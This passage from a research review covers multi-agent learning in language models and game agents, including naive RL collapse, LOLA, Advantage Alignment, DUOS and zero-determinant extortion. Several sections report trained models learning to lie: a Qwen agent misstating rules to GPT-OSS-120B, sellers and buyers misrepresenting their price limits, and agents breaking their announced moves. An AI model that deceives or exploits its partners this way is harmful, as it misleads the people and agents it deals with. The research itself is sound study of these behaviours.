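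Playing against older versions didn't prevent the collapse. When Piche and colleagues drew half of the opponents from a store of earlier agents, Qwen 2.5 still ended close to greedy play in all three games. Yet most runs reached cooperation in the same games with Advantage Alignment, a learning rule that takes the partner's learning into account. Cooperation was therefore possible with this model in these games, but naive training didn't produce it.

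### Deceiving a fixed partner

Lying helps an agent when its partner treats its messages as true. Piche and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters to play Trust-and-Split against the much larger GPT-OSS-120B, whose weights they kept fixed. The Qwen agent did badly at first, but after about 50 training steps it began to exploit its partner. Its reward then kept rising while the partner's fell. Results are averaged over three runs.

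The agent sometimes misstated which hand beats which. For example, when it held scissors and GPT-OSS-120B held rock, it would claim that scissors beat rock and that it therefore valued the coins more, so GPT-OSS-120B should ask for fewer. GPT-OSS-120B accepted such claims.

A lie that the partner believes raises the liar's payoff for the round from 5 points to 10, so training an agent on its own payoff rewards lying. This form of defection is profitable only if the partner can be persuaded to give something up.

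GPT-OSS-120B could have checked the claim against the rules, and it was shown both hands after every round. But Piche and colleagues ran it at low reasoning effort, which limits its reasoning before it answers. In the conversation they examined, its reasoning covered arithmetic and did not address whether its partner might be deceiving it. With more reasoning, it might have detected the false claim and retaliated. GPT-5 nano, also at low effort, proved exploitable in the same way after about 150 training steps, but this was tried only once because of the cost.

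Training an agent on its own payoff doesn't always teach it to exploit a fixed partner. When Piche and colleagues trained new agents against partners that had already learned to reciprocate through Advantage Alignment, the new agents learned to cooperate. But agents trained against GPT-OSS-120B, which was cooperative but easy to exploit, learned to exploit it.

### One-off bargains over a price

An agent that lies in Trust-and-Split may do worse in a later round as a result. In a one-off bargain, the parties never meet again, so a lie can't damage future dealings, but it can still leave the liar worse off if it prevents a deal.

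*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) studied such bargains between a buyer and a seller. The seller's lowest acceptable price, v_S, is always below the buyer's highest acceptable price, v_B. In each round, both send a message and an offer at the same time. If the buyer's offer is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at p, the midpoint of the two offers. The buyer then gains v_B − p and the seller gains p − v_S. The price only determines how they divide the surplus, v_B − v_S, but if they fail to agree, both get nothing.

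Another language model, GPT-5.2, rated the agents' honesty from 0 for an outright lie about the price limit to 4 for being helpful even against one's own interest. Five prompted models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, averaged between 1.0 and 1.3 when they knew both price limits and their partner didn't, which meant they usually made misleading claims without quite lying. Misleading their partner didn't help them much, since the better-informed side received less than half the surplus on average.

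Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B, with its written reasoning switched off, to increase its own share of the surplus as a buyer, as a seller or in both roles. They used GRPO and a variant called CISPO. Their version of GRPO stops adjusting a token's probability once it has changed by about 20% in the favoured direction, while CISPO keeps adjusting it but limits each token's weight.

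The table shows how training in one role changed an agent's behavior when it knew both limits and faced an untrained partner. Price changes are fractions of the surplus, and honesty is scored from 0 to 4.

| Trained role and method | Change in price | Change in the agent's honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer, GRPO | −0.45 | −0.35 |
| Buyer, CISPO | −0.46 | −0.36 |
| Seller, GRPO | +0.35 | −0.44 |
| Seller, CISPO | +0.47 | −0.72 |

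Both kinds of agent got better prices and received lower honesty ratings. The seller trained with CISPO pushed the average price slightly above the buyer's limit. The buyer's average payoff fell from 63% of the surplus to −3%, although it could have walked away at no loss. Some of the seller's success therefore came from facing a poor bargainer.

The honesty ratings may overstate how much the agents learned to lie. The judge saw the offers as well as the messages, and its scale gives high scores for helping the other side, so a seller that demands more could receive a lower rating without making a new false statement. Miceli-Barone and colleagues found that training changed the offers more than the language. In one example, the trained seller's opening message was as bland as the untrained model's, but it asked for $7.00 when the buyer's limit was $6.17.

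When the trained policy played both roles, the terms shifted in the seller's favor and the agents made fewer deals. In their detailed results, Miceli-Barone and colleagues report that two trained agents lost up to 8% of the surplus in combined payoff. Their main text puts this loss at up to 14%, but in the detailed results that figure is for a trained seller facing an untrained buyer. In both cases the loss came from failed deals, since a higher price only moves money from the buyer to the seller.

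A larger trained buyer eventually learned to be greedy without losing many deals. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters against a fixed copy of the same model. The software stopped the seller from accepting less than its cost, C. If the buyer had a budget B and paid a price P, its reward was

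(B − P) / |B − C|.

The buyer received a reward of 0 if there was no deal and −1 if it offered more than its budget. In some negotiations no price suited both sides, so the buyer also had to learn when to walk away.

Liu and colleagues describe four phases of training:

1. **Greed (iterations 0–12).** The untrained buyer opened close to its full budget. It learned to open much lower and got better prices.
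2. **Deadlock (12–20).** Its opening offers became so low that many negotiations failed.
3. **Concession (20–30).** It raised its opening offers slightly, and more sellers agreed.
4. **Persuasion (30–60).** It lowered its opening offers again, but still reached a deal about 90% of the time by negotiating for longer.

After training, the buyer captured 84% of the available surplus in its completed deals, up from 24%. A prompted GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort captured 44%. Liu and colleagues attribute the last phase to better persuasion, but the buyer might also have learned which sequence of offers this particular seller would accept. Learning this seller's responses can't be the whole explanation, because the trained buyer also earned more than any prompted buyer when GPT-5.4 was the seller.

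Against GPT-5.4, however, the trained buyer closed 75% of the deals that could have benefited both sides, while a GPT-5.4 buyer closed 91%. The trained buyer earned more for itself but more often left both sides with nothing.

This experiment measured surplus, not honesty, but in one of its conversations the buyer appears to lie. The buyer had a budget of $56, opened at $10 and later told the seller that it could go no higher than $30, which became the agreed price. That claim misrepresented the buyer's valuation, but a single conversation doesn't show how often training produced such claims.

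### Lying to partners one will meet again

*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined lying in repeated games, but with prompted models. GPT-5.2, Llama-4-Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6 played in groups of five for ten rounds. In every round, each model wrote a private plan, announced a move to the group and then chose its actual move. Afterwards, it could see which players had made the moves they announced.

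Repetition didn't make the models reliably honest. The share of announcements that a model broke ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.6 in one game to 98.6% for Llama-4-Maverick in another, and every model's rate varied widely between games. In the conditions with the most broken announcements, the model's private plan already included the deviation in more than 90% of cases. But the prompt had separate questions about what each model would do and what it would tell the others, which may have suggested that the two could differ.

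An agent can break its announcement by cooperating as well as by defecting. In the Diner's Dilemma, five players split a restaurant bill equally, so each gains by ordering the expensive meal, but all do better if everyone orders the cheap one. GPT-5.2 and Llama-4-Maverick both broke their announcements in more than 96% of cases. The GPT players announced the cheap meal and ordered the expensive one, earning 2 points each. The Llama players did the reverse and earned 2.99.

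When one Claude model joined four GPT models in this game, they first announced the cheap meal but ordered the expensive one. They kept ordering the expensive meal throughout, but by the fourth round they were announcing it truthfully. By then, like the greedy pairs in Trust-and-Split, they were honest but did not cooperate.

A player that believed the others could score poorly. A single Llama player among four Claude players tended to order the cheap meal when the Claude players announced that they would, but they ordered the expensive one. It earned 0.02 points a round, compared with their 2.62, and the gap persisted over all ten rounds. None of these models had been trained to exploit such a partner. GPT-OSS-120B made a similar mistake when it believed an agent that had been trained to do so.

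Models can also become more deceptive by rewriting their own instructions. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had pairs of models compete for a client's business, then let them revise their written strategies after seeing the result. In the setting that permitted deception, a Qwen model's success rate rose from 12% to 56% after one revision, and the model made more false claims. The experiment provides little evidence about whether training destroys cooperation that would benefit both sides, because the model's weights didn't change and only one bidder could win.

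### Short games, prompts and larger models

The length of the games is unlikely to explain the collapse into greed that Piche and colleagues found. They saw no difference when games had a random length instead of a fixed one, so naive training can end in greed without backward induction from a known last round. The same Qwen model also learned to cooperate in ten-round games under Advantage Alignment, which suggests that ten rounds can be enough for cooperation to develop.

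The choice of prompt casts more doubt on the results from before training than on those from after it. Piche and colleagues found that behaviour could depend on the format in which they asked for a move, and for each game they used one format that worked well enough. A different format might have made the untrained models look more or less cooperative. The format is less likely to explain the results after training, because several model families became greedy in three games with quite different prompts.

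A larger gap is that Piche and colleagues trained each agent on one game and rewarded only its own payoff, whereas a developer would normally train a model on many tasks, some of which might reward honesty or cooperation. Their results therefore don't show whether a model that had learned greed in one game would also become greedy elsewhere.

There is some evidence that cooperation learned in one game can carry over to others. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on examples of forward-looking reasoning from a public goods game, in which players choose how much to contribute to a shared pool. The model then cooperated more in three other games as well. However, it was trained on selected examples, 98% of which ended in cooperation, rather than on its own payoff, so the result doesn't show that greed also carries over.

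The models' size is the hardest objection to answer. The largest model trained in any of these experiments had 30 billion parameters, and it learned only one-off bargains. The models trained in repeated games were smaller. Frontier models took part only as prompted players or fixed opponents, so the experiments provide no comparable result for the frontier models of late 2026.

Affonso's measurements suggest one reason a larger model might behave differently. Naive learners that begin as unconditional cooperators tend to stop cooperating, while those that begin close to tit-for-tat can continue. The initial payoffs of Piche and colleagues' small models don't show which kind of cooperator they were. Claude Opus 4.6 has a degree of reciprocity of 0.88, which would give a partner good reason to cooperate, so two copies of such a model might keep cooperating even under multi-agent GRPO.

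A known last round could still undermine reciprocal strategies. Training would remove the cooperation that Claude Opus 4.6 showed in that round, and defection could then spread to earlier rounds, one at a time, as in backward induction. A random ending would avoid this problem, so it is the better test of whether strong initial reciprocity survives own-payoff training.

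## Learning rules that account for the partner's learning

Naive learners rarely become strong reciprocators, because the benefit of reciprocating comes from its effect on the partner's learning, which they do not take into account. An agent that uses opponent shaping, by contrast, chooses its behaviour or updates by considering how they will change what its partner learns. Despite the name, the partner need not be an adversary.

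A shaping agent still seeks only its own payoff, so it isn't necessarily kinder than a naive one. Suppose Bill notices that Rose is learning to keep her cap more often. If he only predicts her next change and responds to it, he treats that change as fixed and keeps his own cap. If he cares about her payoff as much as his own, he hands over his cap even when she keeps hers. If he wants to shape what she learns, he hands over his cap only after she has handed over hers, so that she learns she does better by swapping.

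### Deriving LOLA

Foerster and colleagues turned this idea into a learning rule, LOLA. *LOQA* (2024), which develops a later rule of the same kind, credits LOLA with introducing opponent shaping. Let V₁ and V₂ be the two agents' expected returns and θ₁ and θ₂ their policy parameters, such as the probabilities of cooperating after each outcome. The derivation has three steps.

1. **The partner's update.** LOLA assumes that the partner is a naive learner with learning rate η. Its next step is Δθ₂ = η · ∂V₂/∂θ₂.
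2. **Substitution.** A naive agent maximises V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent maximises V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), its return after the partner has taken that step. If the step is small, this is approximately V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + Δθ₂ · ∂V₁/∂θ₂.
3. **The new gradient.** The partner's step depends on θ₁, because what the partner gains by changing depends on how the agent plays. Taking this into account, the agent changes θ₁ in the direction

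∂V₁/∂θ₁ + η · (∂V₁/∂θ₂) · (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂).

The first term is the naive gradient. In the second term, ∂V₁/∂θ₂ measures how much the agent would gain from a change in the partner's policy, and the mixed derivative measures how much the agent can influence that change. Foerster and colleagues hold ∂V₁/∂θ₂ constant when they differentiate, so the second term captures only the agent's effect on the partner's learning. If an agent predicts the partner's step but treats it as fixed, its gradient lacks the second term.

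### Why LOLA favours tit-for-tat

The effect of the extra term is easy to calculate in Wolfe and Plotkin's game, where cooperating costs c and brings the partner b. Take b = 1 and c = 0.5, and let both players cooperate half the time whatever happened before, so that p = q = 0.5. With η = 1, four kinds of learner would change their probabilities in these directions:

| Learner | Gradient for p | Gradient for q | Moves toward |
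|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | −0.25 | −0.25 | Always-defect |
| Predicts the partner's step and replies to it | −0.125 | −0.375 | Always-defect |
| Maximises the sum of both payoffs | +0.25 | +0.25 | Always-cooperate |
| LOLA | +0.25 | −0.75 | Tit-for-tat |

Only LOLA raises p while lowering q. The partner gains from cooperating if br₁ − c is positive, where r₁ is the LOLA agent's degree of reciprocity. A higher p₁ makes the partner's cooperation more rewarding, and a higher q₁ makes its defection more rewarding. Since the LOLA agent benefits when the partner cooperates, LOLA's extra term adds 0.5η to the gradient for p₁ and subtracts 0.5η from the gradient for q₁. If η is below 0.5, p₁ still falls because of the naive term, but q₁ falls faster, so reciprocity grows.

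Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 0, −1, −2 and −3 and a discount factor of 0.96. Mutual cooperation therefore earns −1 a round and mutual defection −2. Over 50 runs with exact gradients, pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 and mostly played tit-for-tat, while pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98. When the agents had to estimate their gradients from games they had played, the LOLA pairs averaged −1.17.

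An agent also has a selfish reason to adopt LOLA. In a separate comparison, switching from naive learning to LOLA raised an agent's average reward from −1.99 to −1.28 if its partner stayed naive, and from −1.54 to −1.04 if its partner already used LOLA. Foerster and colleagues then tried a second-order version, which assumes the partner uses LOLA. Against a LOLA agent, it earned −1.17, less than the −1.04 ordinary LOLA earned. They didn't test partners that search for exploits without using gradients, and they expected that such partners might find one.

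### What LOLA has to know

To calculate the extra term, an agent needs the partner's parameters, payoffs, learning rule and learning rate. It can estimate the parameters by fitting a model to the partner's observed moves, but this makes LOLA less effective. Foerster and colleagues tested this in the Coin Game, where two agents move around a grid, earn 1 point for any coin they take and lose 2 whenever the other takes a coin of their colour. About 80% of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were of their own colour when they could see each other's parameters, and about 60% when they had to estimate them. Naive agents picked up coins regardless of colour.

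When both agents use LOLA, each wrongly assumes that the other is a naive learner. *COLA* (2022) describes LOLA agents as "arrogant", since each expects to shape its partner without having to adapt to being shaped. LOLA can also move agents away from a stable point that they have already reached. COLA replaces the agents' inconsistent assumptions with updates that are consistent with each other. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) addresses a different weakness, that LOLA's result can depend on how researchers encode a policy as parameters.

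LOLA is hard to scale to language models. According to Piche and colleagues, the computation it requires grows with the square of the number of parameters. For two models with 7 billion parameters each, the full table of mixed derivatives would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries.

### Advantage Alignment

*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* avoids these derivatives by assuming instead that the partner aims to maximise its own return and chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the partner's expected return from that action. An agent can then influence its partner by changing these expected returns.

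Suppose Rose handed over her cap last week, which was good for Bill. If Bill does something good for Rose this week, he raises the return on her handing it over, and she becomes more likely to do it again. If she kept her cap, he can lower the return on keeping it by hurting her this week. Bill should therefore judge this week's action partly by its effect on Rose, counting a benefit to her in the action's favor if he has recently done well and against it if he has done badly.

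Let A₁(t) and A₂(t) be the agent's and the partner's advantages in round t. In the ordinary update, A₁(t) determines whether the agent's action becomes more or less probable. Advantage Alignment replaces it with

A₁(t) + βδ · A₂(t) · [δA₁(t − 1) + δ²A₁(t − 2) + …].

- A₁(t) is what the current action does for the agent itself.
- The sum in brackets records how well the agent has recently done, with the latest rounds counting most.
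- A₂(t) is what the current action does for the partner.
- β stands for how strongly the partner responds to differences in return. In practice, researchers use it to set the weight of the second part.

This example uses the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, with δ = 0.9, β = 1 and a partner that cooperates half the time. Compared with an agent that also cooperates half the time, cooperation has a current-round advantage of −0.75 for the agent and +1.75 for the partner. For defection, these values are +0.75 and −1.75. If the agent's advantage was +1 in each of the last two rounds, the sum in brackets is 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71. If it was −1 in both, the sum is −1.71.

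| Last two rounds | Action now | Own part | Alignment part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Cooperate | −0.75 | +2.69 | +1.94 |
| Good | Defect | +0.75 | −2.69 | −1.94 |
| Bad | Cooperate | −0.75 | −2.69 | −3.44 |
| Bad | Defect | +0.75 | +2.69 | +3.44 |

The agent's own part favours defection in every case. After good rounds the alignment part outweighs it, so training makes cooperation more likely, but after bad rounds both parts favour defection. An agent trained on the sum of both payoffs would give A₂(t) a weight of +1 in all four rows, so it never learns to retaliate.

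The sum is empty in the first round, so the rule treats an agent's opening move as a naive learner would. The agent learns to open with cooperation only if its partner's later responses make that worthwhile.

*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* proves that, under certain conditions on the parameters, LOLA's extra term is also a product of the two agents' advantages. It also proves that the alignment part is zero whenever the agents are in equilibrium. The rule therefore doesn't disturb stable cooperation, but it also doesn't help two agents leave permanent mutual defection once they have fully settled there, because that is an equilibrium too.

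The method extends to more than two agents. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives the formula, which adds one alignment term for each partner. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* reports a test in which seven agents harvest apples that grow back only near other apples. Five were copies of one trained agent, and the other two were exploiters. On a scale where a random agent scores 0 and a trained exploiter scores 1, the best of ten Advantage Alignment agents scored 1.63, while no other method averaged more than 0.94.

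### Payoffs with language models

Piche and colleagues applied Advantage Alignment to the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 in the three games where naive training had made it greedy. They trained eight agents for each game and then froze their weights. The results for the two splitting games are averages over all eight agents. The results for the prisoner's dilemma are approximate, and those against a defector are calculated from Piche and colleagues' description of an agent that cooperates only in the first of ten rounds.

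| | Prisoner's dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with a copy of itself | About 3 | 109.8 | 41.6 |
| Agent against a cooperator | About 3 | 134.0 | 44.9 |
| The cooperator's payoff | About 3 | 102.7 | 37.1 |
| Agent against a defector | About 0.9 | 82.0 | 26.2 |
| The defector's payoff | About 1.4 | 86.5 | 30.0 |
| For comparison: two defectors | 1 | 82.5 | 27.5 |
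| For comparison: two cooperators | 3 | 127.5 | 50 |

Defectors earned slightly more than the trained agents they played against, but much less than they could have earned by cooperating. In Trust-and-Split, a greedy agent earned 30.0 with a trained partner, while a copy of that partner earned 41.6 with it. The trained agents also forgave partners that returned to cooperating. In one game of Trust-and-Split, a partner claimed coins that were worth more to the trained agent. The agent responded by claiming coins that were worth more to the partner, then went back to cooperating once the partner did.

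Instructions alone didn't produce this behaviour. When Piche and colleagues told the untrained model to play tit-for-tat, it did so fairly well in the prisoner's dilemma but failed to both cooperate and resist exploitation in the two splitting games.

The agents partly exploited unconditional cooperators, which a tit-for-tat player would never do. Because these partners never retaliate, the agents had no reason to hold back. In Split No-Comm, they earned 6.5 more than a cooperator would have in their place, and their partner earned about 25 less as a result.

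Some of this exploitation probably comes from failed training runs, since two of the eight agents turned greedy in each splitting game. If those two played like pure defectors, the other six would have averaged about 131 in Split No-Comm, compared with 114 for the cooperators. In Trust-and-Split, the same calculation gives about 43 for the six successful agents and 44 for the cooperators. The successful agents may have exploited cooperators only in Split No-Comm.

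### A new learner against a frozen agent

A fixed defector is a weak test because it doesn't search for weaknesses. Piche and colleagues ran a stronger test by training a new agent to earn as much as it could from the frozen agents in Trust-and-Split. The new agent learned to cooperate with them.

This suggests that the frozen agents' retaliation deters greed, and that their cooperation can survive an opponent that tries other strategies. But the new agent was another small Qwen model, trained by one method, and a more skilful negotiator might still deceive the frozen agents. Piche and colleagues tested particular opponents and offer no worst-case guarantee.

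### Which parts of the training matter

Besides the alignment term, the method uses saved earlier agents as opponents and estimates advantages by comparing games with the same random draws. Piche and colleagues removed each part in turn and measured the reward agents got when playing copies of themselves, averaged over three runs.

| Training | Prisoner's dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
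|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| Without earlier agents | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| Without matched random draws | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
| Without the alignment term (β = 0) | 1.0 | 83.5 | 29.0 |

The alignment term was necessary in every game. Training against earlier opponents mattered most in Split No-Comm, where agents that met only their latest copies became greedy. Matched draws mattered most in Trust-and-Split, where hands and conversations vary so much from game to game that learning stalled without matching. Matching has no effect in the prisoner's dilemma, which has no random draws.

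When the alignment term's weight, β, was too large, agents learned to increase the term by producing negative advantages for themselves. This works because if an agent has recently done badly and its current action hurts its partner, both factors in the term are negative and their product is positive. Piche and colleagues therefore used the smallest β that reliably prevented greed, which was 0.5 in the prisoner's dilemma, 1 in Split No-Comm and 2 in Trust-and-Split.

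### Failed runs and failed transfers

Piche and colleagues attribute the failed runs to a technical fault. The probabilities the software assigned to the model's words during play drifted from those it used in training, which led to bad updates. The models then stopped following the required format, and repeated attempts to get a valid answer left time for fewer training steps. The fault may be fixable, but a developer who trains a single agent would still have about a one-in-four chance of getting a greedy one.

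The method also failed on Olmo3, another model with 7 billion parameters and the only other one they tried. They trained it on Trust-and-Split with the settings they had chosen for Qwen. In all three runs, its choices became increasingly random after about 400 steps, and its answers became malformed. Different settings might have worked, so the result is only weak evidence that Olmo3 could not learn to reciprocate. But the evidence that the method works on language models still comes from a single model family.

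Small networks have also given mixed results. In *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, they learned something close to tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce this in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* and failed in all six runs. They rebuilt the method because the original code for that experiment wasn't available, so their version may have differed in some important detail.

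### Discovering a learning rule

Lee and colleagues developed DUOS, a method that searches for a learning rule instead of deriving one. The rule is a small neural network that adjusts a second network, the agent's policy. In the prisoner's dilemma, the policy gives a probability of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes.

After each match of 20 rounds, a learning rule updates the agent's policy. For each situation, the rule takes as input how often the situation arose, how often the partner cooperated in it, the agent's probability of cooperating and its average reward. The rule also uses the agent's own payoff table and a memory of earlier matches. For each situation, it outputs a change of up to 1 in the log-odds of cooperating. A change of +1 raises a probability of 50% to 73%, so going from 50% to 99% takes at least five matches.

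To find a good rule, Lee and colleagues simulated lifetimes of 100 matches, each starting from a random policy. They ran four lifetimes from the same starting point with random changes to the rule's outputs, and reinforced the changes that led to higher payoffs than in the other three lifetimes. The score weighted early matches more heavily, so a rule had to improve the policy quickly and keep payoffs high later. Of the partners, 40% were copies of the agent, 40% were naive learners, and the rest almost always cooperated or almost always defected.

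When the agent played a copy of itself, Lee and colleagues credited both copies with the average of their two payoffs. Although this resembles training an agent to care about its partner, they argue that it is still a way to maximise one copy's own payoff, because the game is symmetric and both copies use the same rule. But it removes the conflict of interest from two fifths of the training, so cooperation between copies is less surprising than it would be between separately trained agents.

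They then made the rule harder to exploit. In each of six rounds, they froze it and trained a new opponent to earn as much as possible from it. This exploiter could see the agent's current policy before choosing its own. Exploiters made up 30% of the partners in the next stage of training.

The exploiters clearly helped in matching pennies, a game in which one player wins what the other loses. Lee and colleagues measured how much more a fresh exploiter could earn against the rule than a standard strategy could, and this advantage fell from 0.376 to 0.144. In the prisoner's dilemma, where the standard strategy was tit-for-tat, it fell only from 0.106 to 0.078, a drop that could be due to chance.

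### DUOS against other learners

Lee and colleagues entered DUOS in a prisoner's dilemma tournament of nine learning methods, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each pair played 50 matches. The LOLA and proximal LOLA agents estimated their partner's policy from its moves. SHAPER, an earlier method, trains an agent to influence naive learners over many matches.

| Partner | DUOS's average payoff | Partner's average payoff |
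|---|---|---|
| Another DUOS agent | 2.93 | 2.93 |
| LOLA | 2.58 | 2.76 |
| SHAPER | 1.93 | 2.13 |
| Proximal LOLA | 1.28 | 1.48 |
| Naive learner | 3.96 | 0.90 |

DUOS came first in the tournament, with an average payoff of 2.18 against other methods, ahead of LOLA with 1.96. It earned less than its partner in six of its eight pairings, but the ranking was based on total payoffs, not pairings won. Much of its lead came from its success against the naive learner, though without that pairing it would still have come first, with 1.93 to LOLA's 1.83.

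The naive learner ended up cooperating in 93% of rounds, while DUOS cooperated in only 16%. The naive learner averaged 0.90, less than the 1 it would have earned from mutual defection. This goes further than extortion, which leaves the partner something to gain by cooperating. To find out how, Lee and colleagues replayed the games with DUOS's final policy in place from the first match, and the naive learner cooperated in only 14% of rounds. DUOS had led it to cooperate by changing its policy over time, as one would expect of opponent shaping.

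DUOS agents cooperated with one another even when they came from different training runs, but DUOS and proximal LOLA agents stayed close to mutual defection when paired. These results therefore don't show that shaping agents generally cooperate with one another.

DUOS did less well in other games. It came second in matching pennies and third of five in the Coin Game. In two games where it reused the rule learned in the prisoner's dilemma, it came third and fifth of seven. It had the best average among the four methods that played all five games. But the Coin Game has too many situations to adjust each one separately, so Lee and colleagues used a simpler rule there, which could only scale the ordinary policy update up or down. The learned rule left that update almost unchanged, so it did no shaping.

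### Access to the partner

The main objection to opponent shaping is that it requires information a real partner would keep private. Advantage Alignment needs the partner's advantages throughout training, and these depend on the partner's rewards. This isn't a problem when a developer trains two copies of its own model, because the developer calculates both copies' rewards anyway. Once trained, the model plays using only its own observations.

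The objection matters when an agent must keep learning from someone else's agent. A buyer doesn't know what a car is worth to the seller, and a seller who expects the buyer to shape its learning has a reason to misstate that value. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* made all valuations public in its bargaining game because its method would otherwise have had an unfair advantage over naive learners.

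DUOS addresses part of this objection because it can keep learning after deployment from its own payoffs and the moves it observes, without knowing the partner's rewards, policy or learning rule. SHAPER can also do this by adapting from its own history, but DUOS keeps the learning rule separate from the policy that the rule adjusts.

Researchers still need the private information while they search for the rule, because they simulate the partners, calculate exact payoffs from both policies and use both agents' payoffs in self-play. They also choose which partners to include. DUOS shaped a naive learner that learned faster than any in its training, so it doesn't need to have trained with exactly the same partner. But neither its training nor its tournaments included language models or people.

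Whether a shaping agent learns to cooperate can depend on its training partners. M-FOS, another method in the tournament, learns how to pick a new policy after each match. When Lee and colleagues trained it only against naive learners, it earned almost four times what its partner would have got from mutual defection, but two copies playing each other scored almost as low as any pair in the comparison. When they gradually replaced the naive learners with other M-FOS agents during training, pairs averaged 2.99 out of a possible 3.

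## Extortion, and how it can turn into cooperation

Tit-for-tat gives both players the same average payoff in the long run. In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, Press and Dyson (2012) showed that a player can also enforce an unequal division, and that a partner interested only in its own payoff does best to accept it. Agents trained to shape their partners' learning often learn such extortionate strategies. But two agents that can extort each other may end up cooperating.

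### A fixed ratio

Let s_X and s_Y be the players' average payoffs over an endless game without discounting, and call the part of each payoff above P the player's surplus. Player X extorts player Y if X's strategy guarantees that

s_X − P = χ · (s_Y − P)

whatever Y does, where the extortion factor χ is greater than 1. With χ = 3, the extorter's surplus over mutual defection is always three times its partner's.

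Press and Dyson give an example with χ = 3 and payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The extorter cooperates with probability 11/13 after CC, 1/2 after CD, 7/26 after DC and 0 after DD, with its own move listed first in each pair. The table shows where these numbers come from.

| Last round | Extorter's surplus | Partner's surplus | Extorter's surplus minus 3 × partner's | Probability of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
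| CC | 2 | 2 | −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
| CD | −1 | 4 | −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
| DC | 4 | −1 | 7 | 0 + 7/26 = 7/26 |
| DD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each probability equals the extorter's last move (1 for cooperating, 0 for defecting) plus 1/26 of the number in the fourth column. Over a long game, the extorter stops cooperating as often as it starts, so the fourth column must average zero. This means that the extorter's average surplus is exactly three times the partner's. The partner can change how often each outcome occurs, but not this ratio.

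Press and Dyson call these strategies zero-determinant because they derived the result by setting a determinant to zero. Tit-for-tat is the fair case, with χ = 1. Other zero-determinant strategies fix the partner's average payoff at any chosen level between P and R, but no player can fix its own payoff this way. A partner can't escape extortion by remembering more of the past, because the extorter scores the same as it would against some partner with a shorter memory.

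The partner still decides how large both surpluses will be.

| Partner's strategy | Extorter's average | Partner's average |
|---|---|---|
| Always-defect | 1 | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 |
| Cooperates at random half the time | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| Always-cooperate | 3.73 | 1.91 |

Full cooperation is the partner's best reply, even though the extorter then defects in 36% of rounds. Raising χ increases the extorter's payoff, but never above 4.33. It also lowers the partner's payoff from full cooperation toward 1, which the partner could get by defecting, so the partner has less reason to cooperate.

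### Why naive learners give in

Unlike most untrained partners, an extorter reciprocates strongly enough to make cooperation worthwhile for a naive learner. Suppose both players are defecting, and the partner cooperates once before going back to defecting. The partner loses 1 point in that round. The extorter then has a 7/26 chance of starting to cooperate, and if it does, it cooperates for two rounds on average. In each of those rounds, the partner earns 4 points more than it would from mutual defection. Its expected gain of about 2.15 points exceeds the 1-point loss, so a learner that adjusts its play to raise its payoff will cooperate more often. The extorter gains three times the partner's net gain.

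Press and Dyson simulated a learner that started by always defecting and repeatedly took small steps that raised its payoff, while the extorter kept χ at 5. They tried many ways of weighting the steps. The extorter always ended up with its maximum payoff of 3.94, and the learner with 1.59. They did not prove that this happens from every starting point.

A naive learner assumes that its partner's strategy is fixed. This assumption is usually wrong, but it holds against a committed extorter, so the learner correctly calculates that its best response is to give in.

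A partner that thinks the extorter might change can instead refuse to cooperate, hoping to get better terms even though refusing hurts both players. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other can accept it or leave both with nothing. A naive learner never refuses in the hope of better terms.

### Language models that shape their partners

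Garcia Segura and colleagues tested whether a language model can learn to take advantage of a partner's learning. Their method, ShapeLLM, trains one agent, the shaper, over trials of five consecutive games, each lasting 20 rounds. The partner is a naive learner that updates its weights after every game. The shaper updates only after the whole trial, to raise its total reward, so it can learn to accept less reward in an early game if that changes how the partner plays later. The shaper's prompt contains the last pair of moves and a tally of all earlier outcomes in the trial.

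Both agents were copies of Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters. Besides the prisoner's dilemma and matching pennies, they played Chicken and the stag hunt. In Chicken, two drivers head toward each other and each prefers that the other swerve. In the stag hunt, two hunters do best by pursuing a stag together, but each can catch a hare alone.

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Shaper's partner |
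|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each on average | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Matching pennies | About 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a bonus for the shaper | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the shaper went further than extortion, as DUOS did with its naive partner. The shaper's partner earned far less than the 1 point it could have secured by defecting. During training, the shaper first cut its own cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept the partner cooperating, and finally lowered it further. By then, the partner may have tried defecting too rarely to learn that it would now earn more that way. Garcia Segura and colleagues measured the payoffs after training ended, so the figures don't show whether the partner would eventually have stopped cooperating.

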